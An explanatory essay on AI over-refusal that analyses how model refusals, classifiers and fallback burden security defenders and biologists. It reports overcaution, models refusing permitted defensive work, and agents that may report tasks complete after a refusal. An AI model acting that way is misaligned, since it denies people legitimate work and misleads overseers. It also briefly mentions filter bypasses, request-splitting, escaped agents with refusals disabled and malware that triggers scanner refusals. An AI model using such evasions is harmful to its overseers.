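# What AI refusals cost defenders, security researchers and dual-use science

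## What a refusal is and when it is a mistake

AI companies build their models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm, such as requests for working malware or for ways to make a virus more dangerous. But people trying to prevent that harm make very similar requests. A security analyst who finds an unfamiliar program on a company server may ask an AI model, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism lets malware survive a restart, and the analyst has to understand it before she can remove the program for good. A person writing malware could ask the same question. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, uses this question to illustrate how people with different purposes can word their requests identically.

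Knowledge or work that can serve both protection and harm is usually called dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "Find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a repair or a break-in. In biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

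Written rules do not easily settle such cases. Anthropic has published a list of what the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, should and should not block. The list classes persistence as a high-risk activity to block, and malware reverse engineering and incident response as benign activities to allow, so the analyst's question falls into both categories.

A refusal is any response in which an AI service withholds help that a user asked for. Campbell and colleagues count three kinds: hard refusals ("I can't help with that"); soft refusals, which deny the request but add an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional; and degraded assistance, which is generic guidance without the detail that would make it useful. Degraded assistance is the hardest to count fairly, because a vague answer can also come from a model that can't give a better one, and the researchers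 identified refusals by matching patterns in the text of the answers.

### Where a service withholds help

Companies withhold help by training the model to refuse, using separate filters, switching the user to a weaker model, and suspending the account. A single service may use all four of these methods.

Developers first train the model itself to refuse. They reward answers that turn down harmful requests, and the model learns to decline politely where it would otherwise have given instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model of February 2026, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The boundary can differ between users. The company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to be more conservative with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

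A safety classifier is a separate automated system, usually a smaller model, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It can act before the main model writes anything or stop an answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. An analyst who uploads a suspicious script with her question can therefore be blocked because of the script, which is the kind of text the classifier is meant to detect.

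Fallback means that the service reroutes a blocked request to a less capable model. In early 2026 OpenAI sent risky-looking traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. Offensive security requests to Fable 5 go to Claude Opus 4.8, and many biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Fallback is still a kind of refusal because the user asked for the stronger model's help and did not get it, although she does get an answer, which Anthropic expects to be helpful for most legitimate requests. How much she loses depends on how much better the stronger model is at her task.

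Users do not always learn that a safeguard has acted. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for giving Fable 5 some invisible safeguards, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) republished. The company had reasoned that a visible safeguard must be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and so catch very few harmless requests. It called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible.

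A suspension affects more than a single request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers customers whose software calls its models through an API. If a customer's traffic shows enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may revoke access to its most cyber-capable models for seven days, unless support staff restore it sooner. If the customer labels each of its users with an identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. One analyst studying malware could therefore in principle lock out her colleagues, and OpenAI concedes that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

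### The two errors and the threshold between them

A service that decides which requests to help with can make two kinds of mistakes. A false refusal, or over-refusal, is when it refuses a legitimate request. Missed misuse is when it helps with a request it should have refused. Engineers call the first a false positive and the second a false negative.

People disagree about which requests "should have been helped." A penetration tester breaks into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points. The work is legitimate by any ordinary standard, but Anthropic deliberately blocks it on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. The tester has met a false refusal, but because the classifier did what its makers intended, a company that measures errors against its own rules would not count it. Published error rates therefore tend to leave out some of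 the refusals that defenders complain about.

A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks and blocks those that score above a threshold. If the company lowers the threshold, the classifier blocks more malicious requests but also more legitimate ones. If the company raises it, the classifier blocks fewer of both. The company can't catch more malicious requests and block fewer legitimate ones just by moving the threshold, because some defenders' requests score higher than some attackers'.

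Companies choose the setting knowingly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the company knows are probably benign but blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Later that June, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The company says this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. So a good part of all false refusals result from a deliberate choice to block some legitimate users' requests in order to stop more harmful ones.

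A better classifier can reduce both errors because it separates the scores of harmless and harmful requests more widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation refused 0.38% of production traffic, while the new system flagged 0.05% in a trial run alongside the live service. Hired testers also found the new system harder to break than any other version the team evaluated. Part of the gain came from reading each answer together with its question, whereas the old filters examined them separately. The result doesn't automatically apply to cybersecurity, where defenders' and attackers' requests may overlap more.

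Other developers work on the same two errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on the misuse detectors for Google's models, treats the share of harmless requests flagged and the share of attacks missed as separate error rates to minimize. OpenAI claims, based on its own measurements across many kinds of requests, that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also warned before the launch that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

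### Why most blocks can fall on legitimate users

Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are legitimate. A filter that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones would block 900 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. About 98% of the 50,850 blocked requests would be legitimate.

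In general, let p be the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. The fraction of blocks that fall on legitimate users is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

When p is very small, most blocked requests will be benign unless f is very small too. In the example, f would have to drop from 5% to about 0.09% before even half of the blocked requests were malicious.

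The same million requests can show what a change of threshold does and what a better classifier does. These figures are illustrative as well.

| Setting | Malicious blocked | Malicious missed | Legitimate blocked | Share of blocks on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (catches 90%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 98.2% |
| Stricter threshold (97%, 15%) | 970 | 30 | 149,850 | 99.4% |
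| Looser threshold (70%, 1%) | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 93.5% |
| Better classifier (95%, 0.5%) | 950 | 50 | 4,995 | 84.0% |

The stricter threshold stops 70 more malicious requests but blocks 99,900 more legitimate ones, or about 1,400 for each additional malicious request stopped. The better classifier improves on the starting point by every measure, but more than four in five of the requests it blocks are still legitimate.

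None of this proves that the filter does more harm than good. At the starting point, it blocks about 56 legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. If each false refusal takes up ten minutes of someone's time, stopping one malicious request uses a little over nine hours of legitimate users' time. That is worthwhile if the request would have led to a ransomware attack on a hospital, but wasted if the attacker gets the same answer from another tool a minute later. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm. Most of the malicious requests in the table would then matter little and a few would matter enormously, a difference that counting blocked requests doesn't capture.

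A published rate also depends on which requests it is measured over. The 5% in the example is a share of security requests, while the 0.05% reported by Cunningham and colleagues is a share of all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons. In another invented case, 1 request in 1,000 touches a filter's subject, and the filter blocks half of those. The rate over all traffic is then 0.05%, which seems negligible, but a specialist has half of their requests on the subject blocked.

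### What a false refusal costs

The most obvious harm from a refusal is that work does not get done. For example, an analyst does not find out how a piece of malware survives a restart, and the malware stays on the server.

Perhaps more often, the defender gets some help, but less than she needed. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose content the service has withheld to narrow the request, focus on a defensive outcome and omit exploit details that the outcome does not require. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants a patch, but it helps less when the defender has to understand the exploit details.

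An extra automated check can also delay an answer, even when the service goes on to deliver it. A user who gets a refusal has to guess the cause and reword the request, and the cause can be obscure. The weapons filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could react to encoded strings and even to git commit hashes, the identifiers that git assigns to every saved change, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*. As one remedy, Anthropic suggested continuing with the older Claude Sonnet 4, which leaves the user with a weaker tool. Fallback has the same effect, except that the switch to a weaker model is automatic.

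Some people give up on a project, or never start it, because they expect the tool to fail them partway. This loss is the hardest to see, since a request that nobody sends leaves no refusal in any log. Verification does not completely remove the problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved security professionals that they may still run into refusals and blocks on work the program allows.

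Refusals cause a different problem for automated agents, programs in which a model carries out a chain of steps on its own. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or finish the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent responding to a break-in may instead fail silently, reporting the task complete while the system remains exposed. They infer this from single exchanges between people and models and did not test agents, but the way a refusal reaches the calling software makes the worry plausible. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss it. In Anthropic's service for hosting agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle.

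Developers can guard against this by watching for the refusal marker and setting up an automatic retry on another model, which Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes in detail. If the second model is overloaded, the API still returns the refusal. The API does not retry by default, so an agent stops at a refusal if its builder did not plan for one.

### Training and testing for refusal

Developers have mostly tested for missed misuse. HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, measures whether models assist with dangerous tasks, and Campbell and colleagues object that tests of this kind treat every refusal as a good result. A refusal-oriented target brings the same idea into training: it is a goal under which a model counts as safe when it declines requests in listed dangerous subjects. Because the subject decides, a model can meet the target by turning away the defender along with the attacker.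 (Other training targets look at the content of the answer or the harm it could do.)

Linder and colleagues use two requests about persistence to show that one subject can cover quite different requests. One asks how to make a script run whenever a user logs into Windows, and the other asks how to make software load every time a Cisco Meraki network device starts. Both fall under the same entry in standard catalogues of attack techniques. The experts who rated them for the study judged the Windows request less risky and technically easier. They also judged it quite common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request quite uncommon.

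Tests for false refusals existed before the present dispute. XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) tested models on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and CyberSecEval 2 added a false refusal rate for security tasks modeled on hacking contests. All three used prompts written for the purpose. Campbell and colleagues believe theirs is the first such dataset from a real event, a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers.

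## The argument that refusals burden defenders more than attackers

Because malicious requests are rare, most of the people a filter blocks can be legitimate users even when the filter works well. Critics of refusals add that a blocked attacker can often get the same help elsewhere, while a blocked defender often can't.

1. Defensive and offensive requests overlap in content.
2. Refusals therefore fall on many defenders.
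3. Determined attackers, meaning those with the skill, money or patience to look for another tool, can replace refused help more easily than defenders can. Law, employers and procurement rules limit which tools defenders may use.
4. The defensive work that refusals prevent matters.
5. So refusing requests because of their subject can do more harm than good.

### Who makes the argument

Campbell and colleagues make almost the whole argument in their Scale AI study. They point out that an attacker can choose a model without safeguards or retrain one until it stops refusing, while a defender inside an organization has to rely on a safeguarded model. They infer that safety mechanisms "may inadvertently advantage attackers". But the study only counted refusals of requests from student defenders in a competition, so the comparison with attackers is inferred rather than measured. In the company's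 plain-language account, Scale Labs asserts without qualification that attackers face no equivalent constraints.

Many security practitioners took up the argument after a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's production systems in July 2026. The responders sent the attacker's commands and code to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

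*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Neither is disinterested, since Delangue's business depends on open models and Sacks was making a case about American competitiveness.

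Security companies make the same case to their customers. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, says refusals create friction for defenders but not for attackers, and calls this a "safety penalty". *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology services firm WWT, argues that refusals affect only people who follow the rules.

Some biologists complain of similar obstacles. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports that Claude Opus refused test prompts about the structure of DNA and the question "what is a k-mer?" (a k-mer is a fixed-length stretch of genetic sequence). In the same week, the model freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

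### Objections to the premises

Attack and defense draw on the same knowledge. In his essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares this to medicine, where nobody can teach doctors to treat poisonings without also teaching them how to poison. But two requests can draw on the same knowledge and still differ in how much of an attack they carry out. Linder and colleagues give a series of requests about one Python codebase. In the mildest, a user asks a model to find syntax errors; in the next, to find security flaws; and in the last, to write code that exploits the flaws and then run it against targets found online. A service could help with the first two and refuse the last.

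Anthropic lets users find software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 but not develop exploits for them, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. This restriction still covers some defensive work. The bypass that Amazon found in Fable 5 made the model write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw, which security teams often use to understand and fix flaws, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes.

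The number of defenders who run into refusals depends on the filter and the specialty. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because it now permits vulnerability discovery. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which the testing company Vals AI sent the questions that Fable 5 refused to Opus 4.8. The combination scored 75.14% on Vals AI's overall index, and counting the refusals as failures lowered this only to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. These are exam questions, not defenders' requests, but the results suggest that most users would barely notice the refusals while some scientists would meet them often.

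The argument depends mainly on the claim that attackers can replace a model that refuses more easily than defenders can. Cisco Talos explains why most security teams can't run a large model themselves, as Hugging Face did. Buying the processors can take months, the upfront cost is steep, and few teams employ people with the necessary skills. CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026) points out that attackers have no procurement rules or compliance duties to observe.

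The main objection concerning attackers is that people go to considerable trouble to use hosted models, which suggests they find the alternatives worse. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign whose operators split their work on Anthropic's service into requests that looked harmless. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a scientist who apparently reached Claude from an unsupported region through virtual servers in the United States, though Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers it cut off meant any harm. A safeguard can also be useful without being unbreakable. Axios reports that Anthropic's stated aim is for any remaining way around its filters to be narrow or very expensive to produce.

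A substitute may also cover only part of what an attacker wants. After the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, security leaders argued in an open letter that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who defended the model, said that only Anthropic's more restricted Mythos models could turn such proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If he was right, attackers at that time could find substitutes for only the less dangerous part of the help.

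Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, argues that defense improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that defenders had only a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) replies, in effect, that finding flaws faster makes an organization safer only if it can also fix them. A team with hundreds of known flaws still unfixed loses little when a model refuses to find another. This objection is weaker during a live break-in, when responders need the refused analysis to get the intruder out.

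Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because a few prevented attacks could outweigh many lost tasks if the attacks are bad enough. Settling this means comparing the harm refusals prevent with the value of the tasks they block.

### When refusing pays

Consider a class of requests that a service could either refuse or answer. As before, p is the share of requests that are malicious, and t and f are the shares of malicious and legitimate requests that the service refuses. The comparison needs four more quantities:

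- a, the share of the refused help that attackers cannot replace
- d, the share of the refused help that defenders cannot replace
- H, the average harm that one successful misuse does
- V, the average value of one defensive task

Refusing pays only if

p × t × a × H > (1 − p) × f × d × V.

The left side is the harm that refusals prevent, and the right side is the defensive value they destroy, both per request received. Linder and colleagues similarly weigh how much a response helps an attack, and how harmful that attack is, against the response's value to defenders. They use expert ratings in broad categories and let each organization decide how to balance the two.

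In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is malicious. It refuses 80% of the malicious requests, and the attackers replace 90% of the help they lose. It also refuses 20% of the legitimate requests, and the defenders replace 50% of the help they lose. The service therefore refuses 800 malicious requests but prevents the equivalent of only 80 misuses. It also refuses 199,800 legitimate requests, which prevents the equivalent of 99,900 defensive tasks, or about 1,250 for each misuse prevented. The refusals therefore do more harm than good unless one misuse does at least about 1,250 times as much harm as one defensive task does good.

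Rearranging the inequality shows where this number comes from:

H / V > [(1 − p) / p] × [f / t] × [d / a] = 999 × 0.25 × 5 ≈ 1,250.

Malicious requests are rare, which contributes a factor of 999. The filter can partly tell attackers from defenders, which divides that by four, and attackers can find substitutes more easily, which multiplies the result by five. Even if both groups could replace equal shares of the help, a misuse would have to do about 250 times as much harm as a task does good to justify the filter. So in this example, the asymmetry that critics stress matters less than the fact that defenders far outnumber attackers.

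Whether the average misuse exceeds the break-even ratio of 1,250 depends on how much damage it does and how much a defensive task is worth. If an average task is worth $500, perhaps a few hours of an analyst's time, the break-even harm is roughly $625,000 per misuse. If the average misuse does $250,000 of damage, 500 times the value of a task, refusing costs more than it saves. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

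| Case | Changed assumption | Harm needed, as a multiple of V | Harm assumed, as a multiple of V | Does refusing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 1,250 | 500 | No |
| Possible pandemic | Average harm is $10 million | 1,250 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Novice attackers | They replace 20% of the help, not 90% | 156 | 500 | Yes |
| Good substitute for defenders | They replace 95% of the help, not 50% | 125 | 500 | Yes |
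| Good substitutes for both | Attackers replace 99%, defenders 95% | 1,250 | 500 | No |

Even a very small chance of a pandemic can push the average harm above the break-even figure. If one misuse in a million led to a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the average harm per misuse would be $10 million, 16 times that figure. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers biological weapons the gravest concern because they could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against.

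But the result is also fragile in the other direction. If only 1 in 100,000 biology requests were malicious, the break-even harm would rise to about $62.5 million and refusing would no longer be worthwhile. Refusing would also stop being worthwhile if the average blocked task were worth more than about $8,000, which is quite possible in medical research. SFist also reports that scientists warn tighter limits could hold back drug discovery. Nobody knows the chance of a pandemic per misuse to within a factor of ten, so the inequality can't show whether refusing is worthwhile in biology, but it does explain why a developer might accept many more false refusals there than in cybersecurity.

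Novices matter because they depend more on the tool they have. Schneier on Security describes a growing gap between skill and ability, since people who could never have written an attack themselves can have an AI model carry one out. They are usually not bound by the norms of any profession. With the figures in the table, refusing novices is worthwhile if the average novice does more than about $78,000 of damage. Schneier nevertheless expects guardrails to fail in the long term, because people will share capable open models much as they once shared ready-made hacking tools. In the inequality, this means *a* will fall toward zero even for novices.

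Critics of refusals often cite defenders who found a good substitute, but a good substitute reduces the burden on defenders and attackers alike. A post on bede.im describes how its author and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research a way of removing human DNA from patients' samples, so that sequencing can pick out the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Quick gave two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 85% each and the older Claude Opus 5 75%. DeepSeek's complete answer cost five cents. Quick wrote the only question and graded the answers. Still, with these substitutes available, the refusal apparently did little to hinder the researchers and would have done little to hinder an attacker.

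Fallback also provides a substitute answer from the weaker model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Where safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the switch lowers performance.

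The last row of the table bears on the common claim that open models are now about as good as hosted ones. If that is true for everyone, refusals prevent very little harm and destroy very little value, and the balance between the two can stay the same. The claim counts against refusals only if attackers can use open models and many defenders can't. Procurement rules, hardware and staffing therefore matter more to the argument than model quality. Cisco Talos proposes that organizations run their own models or automatically send refused requests to a model they control. If enough defenders did this, d would fall and the case against refusals would weaken.

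Multiplying averages can mislead, because the attackers who do the most harm may also have the best substitutes. Suppose skilled attackers send 10% of the malicious requests, do 90% of the harm and can replace 99% of the help. Novices send the rest and can replace 20%. Counted by request, attackers can't replace 72% of the help. The inequality should use the figure weighted by harm, which is only about 9%. Linder and colleagues believe that real cyber risk is roughly like this, with much of it coming from a small number of capable groups that can adapt or develop their own tools.

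### The weak claim and the strong claim

People who say that refusals hurt defenders may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that refusals do real harm to defenders, which only means that the right side of the inequality is greater than zero. The strong claim is that refusals favor attackers on balance, which means that the right side is greater than the left.

Hardly anyone disputes the weak claim, even at the companies that build the filters. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" when the model came out. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Establishing the weak claim only requires finding legitimate requests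 that a service refused and showing that the refusals did some harm.

To support the strong claim, one would also have to know how often the same service refuses attackers, how much of the help each side can replace, and how the harms compare with the value of the lost work. Even a high refusal rate among defenders gives only f. Advocates differ in how strongly they make the claim. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a relative disadvantage. Moussouris compares the present policy to handing China extra penalty shots while tying the goalkeeper's hands. WWT holds that blanket refusals do little to stop determined attackers and reliably obstruct defenders, but it also accepts that the danger of misuse is real. It recommends giving verified defenders more access while services continue to block ransomware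 and mass data theft for everyone.

The Hugging Face incident supports the weak claim much better than the strong one. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It also found a substitute and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days, although Cisco Talos maintains that the switch delayed the response. The attacker was a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off their refusals. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* observes that guardrails mattered on both sides of the incident, because the defenders' models refused too much and the attacking models had nothing to make them refuse. The incident can't show how well refusals stop attackers, since no service was applying refusals to this attacker.

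CTech, an Israeli technology news site, accepts only the weak claim that safety systems may block legitimate work, and denies that this is a reason to remove them.

Refusals could also help attackers directly, which the inequality leaves out. WWT describes malware whose authors insert text about forbidden subjects, such as weapons, solely to make an AI scanner refuse to read the file. The attacker doesn't need a substitute, because the refusal itself lets the malware through. The resulting losses would belong on the right side of the inequality, along with the tasks that defenders can't finish. The left side would also have to include the attackers whom a service detects and bans after their requests trigger its safeguards.

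## Refusals in defensive security work and AI testing

Studies of how often AI models refuse legitimate security requests have found rates from near zero to 100%. The rates vary so widely partly because the studies tested different models, sent very different requests and counted refusals in different ways.

### The student competition

Campbell and colleagues analyzed 2,390 pairs of prompts and answers from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a student contest. Because the contest was a sanctioned exercise, they treated every prompt as legitimate and every refusal as a mistake.

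The models refused 291 times, or in 12.2% of the exchanges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so they were old when the study came out in March 2026.

Refusals depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response and none about log analysis.

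Refusal rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. The researchers listed eleven terms that attackers commonly use, including "exploit," "payload" and "shell." The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused students more often when the students mentioned having permission. They rejected 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without them. When a prompt contained both one of the eleven terms and a mention of permission, the models refused 50.0% of the time.

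Campbell and colleagues suggest that mentioning permission might backfire because it signals to the model that the request is sensitive, or because the model has learned that people trying to get around its rules often claim to be security researchers. If the second explanation is right, suspicion of such claims has some basis, since anyone can make them.

### How many prompts the rates rest on

The researchers report these rates without saying how many prompts were in each group, but the rates themselves allow an estimate. Let n be the number of prompts with an offensive term. The refusals in both groups have to add up to 291:

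0.305n + 0.112(2,390 − n) = 291.

This gives n ≈ 120, or about 5% of the prompts. The same method works for the other groups. The table shows whole numbers that reproduce the published percentages.

| Prompts | Published refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|
| With an offensive term | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| With a mention of permission | 21.8% | about 29 of 133 |
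| Without one | 11.6% | about 262 of 2,257 |
| Offensive term and permission | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| Offensive term only | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |

The 50% figure therefore seems to come from ten prompts. If mentioning permission made no difference, ten prompts drawn at random from the 118 would still include five or more refusals about one time in seven. This is far too little evidence to conclude that permission and offensive terms increase each other's effect on refusals.

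The difference between prompts with and without offensive terms is much better supported, because chance would very rarely produce a gap of that size. But about seven in eight refusals (255 of 291) came from prompts with none of the eleven terms. The terms may well raise the risk of refusal for a given prompt, but they can't explain most of the refusals, although Campbell and colleagues call them the dominant predictor.

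They also describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, meaning that the prompts ask for the same things in different words, but they compared prompts that happened to contain an offensive term with all the others. Students who write "payload" are probably asking for different things from students who don't, and the models may have responded to that difference. In the appendix, the researchers say they removed offensive terms from refused prompts. However, the instructions printed there tell the rewriting model to remove mentions of permission and keep the offensive terms, and the researchers give no results for removing the offensive terms instead.

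### What counted as a mention of permission

The evidence about permission is also flawed, because some of the phrases counted as mentions of permission can mean something else. The list includes "blue team" and "authorized," but also "our network," "competition" and "defender." People write "our network" without claiming permission for anything, and a student who asked how to turn off Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would apparently have counted as mentioning permission. The researchers kept "PowerShell" from counting as "shell," but they describe no such exception for Windows Defender.

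The rewriting experiment provides better evidence. When the researchers had a model remove the mentions of permission but keep the technical request, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, or 11 fewer refusals among about 133 prompts. It isn't clear whether they rewrote all of these prompts or only the refused ones. If they rewrote only the refused ones, some of the drop would have come from asking again, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The researchers don't report resending the original prompts for comparison.

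Their one printed example shows why it is hard to call every refusal a mistake. A student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train people for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but helped after the rewriting model replaced "competition try-out" with "challenge" and made a few other small changes. The student's purpose was harmless, but the program would work just as well on somebody else's network.

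### How the researchers recognized refusals

The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't help." Some of these phrases are poor evidence of a refusal. A model may write "I'm unable to" because it cannot log into the student's server. They also counted "potentially malicious" and "could be used for," which a good explanation of malware would naturally include. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore include answers that told the student what she needed to know.

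Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The phrase search had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the majority of the raters saw a refusal in only 35%. The search and the raters agreed on 80% of the answers. From these three figures one can reconstruct the whole comparison:

| | Raters saw a refusal | Raters saw no refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Search found a refusal | 65 | 35 |
| Search found no refusal | 5 | 95 |

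About a third of the refusals that the search found were not refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. But the search also missed 5 refusals among the 100 answers it had not flagged, and most answers in the full study were not flagged. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 exchanges, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals would be real and the search would have missed another 105, for a total of 294, almost exactly the published number. This correction is uncertain because it relies on only five missed refusals. Allowing for chance in that number alone gives an overall refusal rate from about 9% to 18%.

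(The researchers describe the 200 answers as a random sample. A random sample should have contained about 24 marked answers instead of 100, so they probably chose roughly equal numbers of marked and unmarked ones. The correction above assumes that they did.)

It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes vague answers. In the paper, the figure covers degraded assistance as well as hard and soft refusals. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes it as outright refusals and adds that counting vague answers would raise the rate. The published phrases fit Campbell's description somewhat better, since none of them can detect an answer that is merely vague. If the students got many such answers, the study undercounts the help they lost.

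### Whether refusals follow words or meaning

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then trained a classifier on these embeddings and tested it on prompts that were not in its training data.

The researchers measured the classifier's success by the "area under the curve," or AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.827 using embeddings, but only 0.572 using offensive terms and mentions of permission together, and 0.569 using the type of task. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful content, rather than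 simply reacting to keywords.

The low score for keywords is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 12% of the refused prompts and 4% of the answered ones contained an offensive term. Terms can't help rank the prompts that lack them, so these percentages alone limit the AUC for offensive terms to about 0.54, even if the terms strongly influenced the models whenever they appeared.

The high score for embeddings shows that something about a prompt's text predicts refusal, but not what. The researchers did not measure how close the prompts were to known harmful requests, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear what the boundary represents. Refused prompts did cluster together. Among the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, against a comparison figure of 12.3%. But if all three models answered the same prompts, some of those ten neighbors would be copies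 of the prompt itself, which would exaggerate the clustering.

The high refusal rate for system hardening doesn't fit the explanation very well. Locking down a server resembles an attack much less than analyzing malware does, yet the models refused to help with it more often. The rate may be high by chance if few students asked about hardening. Seven refusals out of 16 requests would give a rate of 43.8%, but so would 140 out of 320.

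The study doesn't show how much the refusals harmed the students either. The researchers write that they calculated the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, which would have been the most direct evidence of harm, but they don't report the result.

### Newer models asked directly

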